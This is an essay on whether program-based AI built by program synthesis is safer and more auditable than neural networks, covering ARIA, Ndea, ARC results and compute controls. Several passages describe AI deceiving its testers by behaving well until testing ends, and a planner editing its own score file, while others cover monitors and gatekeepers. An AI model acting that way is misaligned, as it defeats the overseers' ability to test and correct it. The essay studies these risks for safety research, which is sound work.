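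The code can also specify the right goal while the robot pursues the wrong one. The robot has to recognize an exit from a camera image, and the developers would probably use a small neural network for that. If they train the network on the 50 mazes, it may learn to respond to green. The program then contains "to = exit", but the robot still goes to the rug. Reading the code would make the engineer more confident in a program with the wrong objective.

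Even a correct and readable objective doesn't reveal the plans that follow from it, because the program works them out when it runs. A parcel company's program might contain the line "maximize parcels delivered" and nothing about parking in front of a rival's depot, yet still arrive at that plan. An engineer would learn more from the list of actions available to the planner. If the planner can choose only routes for the company's own vans, she can rule out many harmful plans without predicting any of them, though the parking plan would still be possible.

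Hubinger and colleagues are most worried about a capable system that understands how its developers are testing it and behaves well only until testing ends. A crude program that did this would need a visible condition, such as a check for whether it was still in the test environment. A planner wouldn't need one, since it could work out at run time that passing the test served its real objective, just as Xu's simulated beings needed no written instruction to lie. But the planner would still need the wrong objective and a model of its developers. An engineer might find one or both in explicit code, while in a neural network they could be spread across millions of weights. This is an advantage for programs, as long as the objective and the model are themselves code.

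### An experiment with mazes

Researchers could test much of this in a small experiment. They would search for maze-solving programs in a language with moves, loops and lists but no built-in route finder, and vary the number of training mazes from one to 10,000. If Hubinger and colleagues are right, planners should become more common as the number of mazes grows and as the search favors shorter programs more strongly, and rarer when the search penalizes running time. If the search never returned a planner, it might be too weak to find one, so the researchers should also check that it finds one when the library includes a route finder.

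The exit would be green in every training maze. In the final mazes, the exit and the green square would be in different places, which would show what each planner was looking for. Repeating the search with 100 differently trained guides would show how often it produced a planner with the wrong objective, and how much that depended on the guide.

To look for behavior like that of the Hugging Face agents, the researchers could add a room containing the file that records the robot's score. Its door would be locked in every training maze and open in the final maze. A planner looking for the exit would walk past the room, while one trying to raise the recorded score would go in and edit the file. Nothing the second planner did in training would have revealed that goal.

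Before the robot ran the final mazes, auditors would read the programs and predict where it would go. Some programs would have a named target, some a long scoring formula, and some a neural network that recognizes the target. Other auditors would examine a network trained on the same mazes, using the best available interpretability tools. If the auditors predicted well only when the program had a named target, developers would have a reason to accept only such programs, and they could measure how much ability was lost as a result.

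## Steering AI development toward program-based systems

A developer who accepts only programs with readable objectives will build somewhat less capable systems than a competitor without that restriction. So even if program-based AI is safer, companies may not choose it. Governments and charities could change that by paying for research that companies neglect, favoring program-based systems when they buy software, or requiring them for certain jobs.

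The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general strategy, which he called differential technological development, in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He thought people probably couldn't stop a technology with large commercial potential, but could influence which technologies came first. For example, he wanted defenses against nanotechnology weapons in place before many countries had those weapons.

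Steering AI development toward program-based systems makes sense only if they are safer than neural networks of the same ability, and if the spending speeds up work on them more than work on neural networks. Some spending could speed up both. For example, a better proof checker helps people verify synthesized programs, but companies can also use it to train language models to write code.

Researchers often use "alignment tax" to mean the ability, time or money given up for a safer design. Gao and colleagues' sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary networks of the same ability, while the guard that Zhu and colleagues put around a controller usually added less than 10% to the running time. If a model costs $100 million to train, a hundredfold increase would raise that to $10 billion. Few companies would pay that voluntarily, but many would accept a 10% increase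 in running time if a large customer insisted.

### Ndea's bet on capability

Ndea, Chollet's laboratory, is trying to build general AI out of programs, but its motive is capability. In its statement on Y Combinator's site, Ndea promises "a factory for rapid scientific advancement" and lists drug discovery, energy and space exploration among the fields that would benefit, but doesn't mention safety.

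Gradient descent, the small-step method that trains neural networks, doesn't work on programs, because no program lies halfway between x+x and x·x. Ndea therefore wants a replacement, which Chollet calls symbolic descent. According to Summify's machine-generated summary of his March 2026 interview, symbolic descent would look for the shortest symbolic model that explains the data. Chollet expects such models to need less data, run more efficiently and generalize better than neural networks.

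When Ndea launched in January 2025, he spoke of "a small but real chance" of a breakthrough, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns like humans* (2025). The summary of the later interview puts the chance at around 10 to 15%.

Safety advocates might hope to get readable code as a by-product, but Ndea could succeed without producing any. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper co-written by an Ndea researcher, proposes a language that a neural network interprets. Macfarlane and colleagues note that the small languages used for program search take a lot of work to create and may not suit new fields. A program in a neurally interpreted language has explicit steps, but an auditor can't look up what a step does, because its meaning depends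 on the network's weights.

Chollet also wants an AI that keeps improving "with no bottlenecks in sight". If Ndea built one before anyone knew how to keep a self-modifying library safe, Bostrom's principle would count against having funded it.

### Projects that start from safety

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI initiative. David Dalrymple, first author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, ran it when work began in 2024. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable jobs, such as balancing an electricity grid, behind a gatekeeper that approved its output only with a mathematical guarantee. Ammann explains in the initiative's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the demonstration was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers.

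ARIA has since abandoned much of that plan. It had set aside £18 million for a group that would develop the specialized machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says every leading model of the previous year was more capable than he had expected, and he now expects many of the necessary skills to appear in commercial models anyway. ARIA canceled the selection of the group shortly before applications closed and moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs.

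It then dropped a planned round of projects in fields such as energy and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* web page that progress at the leading companies had disproved "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The initiative will now try to make society more resilient to AI, and is due to end in late 2027.

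ARIA's plan became outdated because a strategy of developing the safe technology first is much less useful once the other technology is on sale. ARIA did not find that a gatekeeper is impossible. Any new plan to favor program-based AI would face the same problem, since it would start even later.

In 2023, the London company Conjecture proposed something closer to program-based AI. In *Cognitive Emulation*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour suggested building AI that solves problems in steps like those a person would take, and keeping the opaque part of the system as small as possible. Such a system might review a contract by listing the obligations, comparing each one with the law, and then writing its advice, with a record of every step. Leahy and Alfour's motive was safety, since they expected to know in advance what the system could and couldn't do.

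The proposal doesn't require program search, and language models could do the individual steps. As with the program that counts people in a photo, an auditor could then follow the structure but not see why a step went wrong. The system would also have to stay within humanlike reasoning, which is a disadvantage if other companies' systems find better methods that no person would think of.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, calls for "well-founded AI", meaning systems made of parts with exact meanings, joined so that people can work out what the whole will do. Tegmark and Omohundro count him among the supporters of proof-carrying code.

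One of Russell's own projects is an example. In 2013, he, Arora and Sudderth reported on a system for the network that monitors the nuclear test ban. They wrote a probabilistic model of how earthquakes and explosions send signals through the ground to detectors, and the computer worked backward from the signals to the likely events. It missed about 60% fewer events than the system then in use, so in this case the well-founded design also performed better. But geologists already understood how the signals travel, and nobody has a comparable theory of conversation.

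### How program search has done on ARC

The ARC puzzles are a favorable test for program search, because their hidden rules are short. Even so, neural networks are well ahead.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, the most interesting program-based entry. It contains no neural network. It evolves a population of programs, favoring those that describe the examples most compactly, and uses hand-written pattern detectors to suggest changes. The table compares it with entries that rely on neural networks.

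| System | Test | Score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry in the 2025 competition | ARC-AGI-2, private puzzles | 24% | A neural network that kept training during the test |
| AlexNot, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | 13.33% | Program search alone |
| AlexNot and the 2025 winner together | ARC-AGI-2, competition leaderboard | 31.53% | Both |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the March 2026 launch | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% | A language model |
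| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 62.7% | A language model that can keep notes |

Case and Danger reported these results themselves and could see the public puzzles while designing AlexNot. The first three scores also come from different sets of puzzles, so the gain from combining the two systems is uncertain. AlexNot's cost is more striking, at about $0.000035 per puzzle for 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. Case and Danger say this is over 5,000 times cheaper than the leading entries of 2025.

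Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the version made of small video games, depend partly on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% for the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, in a test that cost $26,000. Astra scored 99.9% the same day on a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the model's earlier reasoning and compressing the history tripled GPT-5.6's score. Some of the rise since March may therefore come from better harnesses, but a threefold gain would raise 0.50% to only 1.5%.

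Some of the leading open entries use program search. SOAR, which won second prize for papers in 2025, has a language model write candidate programs and then trains the model on the record of its own search. According to ARC Prize, this raised open models' scores on the first version of the puzzles to as much as 52%, without a hand-built programming language.

ARC Prize (2026) lists the three best open entries on ARC-AGI-3 up to the end of June. All three used language models small enough to run locally, but only the winner, The Duck, wrote programs. It turned each game into Python variables, and its language model, a neural network, wrote code to examine them, made a move and looked at the result. Tufa Labs, which built The Duck, found that giving the model hand-made tools made it play worse. Writing programs was useful, but Tufa Labs attributed its progress mainly to better models and to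 letting the model see images as well as text.

Chollet and colleagues describe the main advance of 2025 as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly revises its solution to one task in response to feedback. This definition makes program search look more successful because it also covers systems that revise neural network weights instead of code. Auditors get the benefits of explicit code only from systems that revise code.

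### Money and hardware

AlexNot may simply be underfunded. Y Combinator lists 15 employees at Ndea. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it for AI. ARIA's £59 million, which has to last more than three years, would cover about an hour of that spending, at roughly $83 million an hour.

Companies have a real reason to spend on neural networks, though. Chollet's own textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, says that they are easy to train and scale very well with more data and larger models. A company that doubles its budget can be fairly confident of getting a better network. Doubling the budget for an unguided program search with ten options at each step doesn't extend the search by even one step, because that would require checking ten times as many candidates.

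According to the summary of the March interview, Chollet thinks similar investment in neglected methods, such as genetic algorithms, could yield comparable breakthroughs. He may be right, but a funder can't infer that from the present gap, which would look the same if program search had less potential. The combination of AlexNot with a neural entry suggests a cheaper plan, in which developers use programs where those work and neural networks elsewhere. This would give up some of the safety benefit, because people would still depend on the networks' answers.

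### A synthesizer is itself a dangerous capability

Suppose the effort succeeds and someone builds a system that can find a program for almost any precise specification. One user might ask it for a program that blocks everyone without a valid password. Another might ask for one that gets into a particular server without a password, a request that is just as precise and easy to test.

The synthesizer's owner could refuse such requests, but that would only be effective while nobody else has a copy. If general AI fits in 10,000 lines, at 40 bytes a line, the code takes up 400 kilobytes, small enough to email. The trillion-weight network in the earlier example takes up 500 gigabytes, over a million times more. Chollet's design also needs a large store of knowledge, which would be harder to steal, though much of that knowledge might already be public.

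Tools for proving programs correct raise a milder form of the same difficulty. Dalrymple wants AI companies to train their models with ARIA's open-source tools, since a proof checker is harder to cheat than ordinary tests. He says this would benefit both sides, but it would also make the companies' neural networks better at programming.

This may still favor defense. Defenders need to rule out every way into a server, which a proof can do, while attackers need only one way in and have no use for a proof. Whether the balance favors defenders in practice depends on how quickly they replace their old software, since attackers can exploit it in the meantime.

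### Controls based on computing power

Governments can monitor neural network development partly because it takes so much hardware. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies can't easily hide a training run of that size, because it needs thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Tegmark and Omohundro also rely on this need for hardware. After securing nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, they would secure AI chips and chip factories, partly because whoever controls these can slow the most advanced AI.

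A program search might not need such chips. A year-long search on 10,000 ordinary processors, each doing 100 billion calculations a second, would use about 3 × 10²² calculations, roughly 1/300 of the EU's threshold. Case and Danger see cheap hardware as an advantage because it would make AI abundant and less concentrated in a few companies. That hope is reasonable for a puzzle solver, but if cheap hardware were enough to build a system that could design a virus, nobody could count the developers, let alone inspect them.

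The danger depends on a search that is powerful and needs little compute, and so far no one has built one. AlexNot needs little compute but solves few puzzles. Systems that do better use large language models, and training those still takes big data centers that governments can see. The systems that are easiest to audit, those with a small model guiding the search or none at all, are also the hardest to find.

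Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would avoid part of the problem, because a large network would discover the knowledge before anyone turned it into code, and inspectors could still find the training run. But the finished code could run on any machine, and the rule that hardware must refuse programs without a safety proof wouldn't affect the billions of processors people already own.

### Rivals who don't switch

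If four of five companies adopt a safer design and the fifth keeps building powerful agents from neural networks, the fifth can still cause a catastrophe. The four might even make this more likely if the safer design makes their products worse and customers move to the fifth.

Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is a global standard similar to the approval process for new medicines, where a company must show government experts that a drug is safe before selling it. In their version, the chips would do the checking automatically, so a company couldn't gain by skipping it. This would work only if all the countries that make or buy advanced chips agreed. ARIA originally hoped to build agreement on a less demanding rule but has backed away from that goal, which suggests that a stricter rule is a long way off.

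A proven program-based system would still help in a negotiation, because governments are more likely to ban a dangerous design if companies can do most of the same work another way. This is a good argument for funding research now. It is a much weaker argument for forcing domestic companies to switch before anyone else does, because they would bear the cost of switching while the danger from abroad remained.

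### Requiring verified code only where it matters most

Governments could require proofs for the software that an attacker or a faulty AI would be most likely to target, without regulating the architecture of AI. This wouldn't depend on rival countries doing the same. For example, a verified barrier around a water plant would protect it from an AI built in any country.

ARIA is now close to this position. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a firewall for the links between sites in power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These links once used dedicated wires and now use the internet. ARIA is also inviting teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs, mostly written by AI, in eight-week cycles. A separate team will attack each component. A US military research project showed over a decade ago that this can work. Its verified components,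 including the seL4 kernel, withstood long attacks by expert testers on real machines, one of them a helicopter with people on board.

Ammann's plan also covers machines that a neural network controls. A monitor would watch the network and hand control to a simpler backup when necessary, and the proof would cover the whole arrangement, much as with Zhu and colleagues' guard for the pendulum. The French research institute Inria and Mitsubishi Electric started a related project in September 2025. As Inria's *Améliorer mutuellement IA et méthodes formelles pour concevoir des systèmes fiables* (2026) explains, many critical industrial systems don't use language models because the models' answers come without guarantees. The partners want to prove that such answers are reliable and to use AI to speed up the proofs.

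Language models, especially open ones, still struggle with languages that support proofs because people have written so few verified programs for them to learn from, according to the Kempner Institute's *Formal Disco* (2026). Proofs also don't correct people's mistakes. Tegmark and Omohundro repeat a claim that for 15 years the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorized launch was 00000000. Even a formally verified lock would have opened for anyone who guessed that code.

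This option only addresses harms that involve breaking into something. It does nothing about an AI that persuades voters or helps a chemist who already has a laboratory. Advocates of program-based AI could fairly say that it protects the targets but leaves the dangerous system unchanged.

### Signs that either course is working

To test whether program-based AI improves as quickly as neural networks when both receive more money, researchers could give a program search and a neural system the same budget on unfamiliar tasks, then raise both budgets tenfold, and then tenfold again. If the program search fell further behind each time, more funding would be unlikely to close the gap. Researchers should also repeat the comparison with a much weaker model guiding the search, because a search that performs badly without a large language model gives little reason to expect a safer architecture. ARC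 Prize plans to release the results of its 2026 competition on December 4. They will show whether entries that write programs still lead on ARC-AGI-3, though the contest doesn't hold budgets equal in this way.

If a company replaced part of a commercial neural network with extracted code, without a subsidy or a legal requirement, that would be stronger evidence than any competition result. It would suggest that the alignment tax had become small enough for companies to accept.

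The best evidence on verified infrastructure would come from having ARIA's testers attack it, spending the same effort on verified components and on ordinary ones that do the same job. If they broke into 12 of 20 ordinary components and none of 20 verified ones, that would be impressive, although the true failure rate of verified components could still be as high as 14%, the upper 95% confidence limit. The testers should also try stolen passwords, faulty hardware and anything else the proofs assume away, because real attackers will.

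The components must then stay verified as their owners update them, at a price a water company can afford. Ammann says the most important applications should come from other people after ARIA's funding ends, so a fair time to judge would be a few years after 2027. The narrower course would be working if utilities were buying verified firewalls by then, but not if the only users were the teams ARIA had paid.
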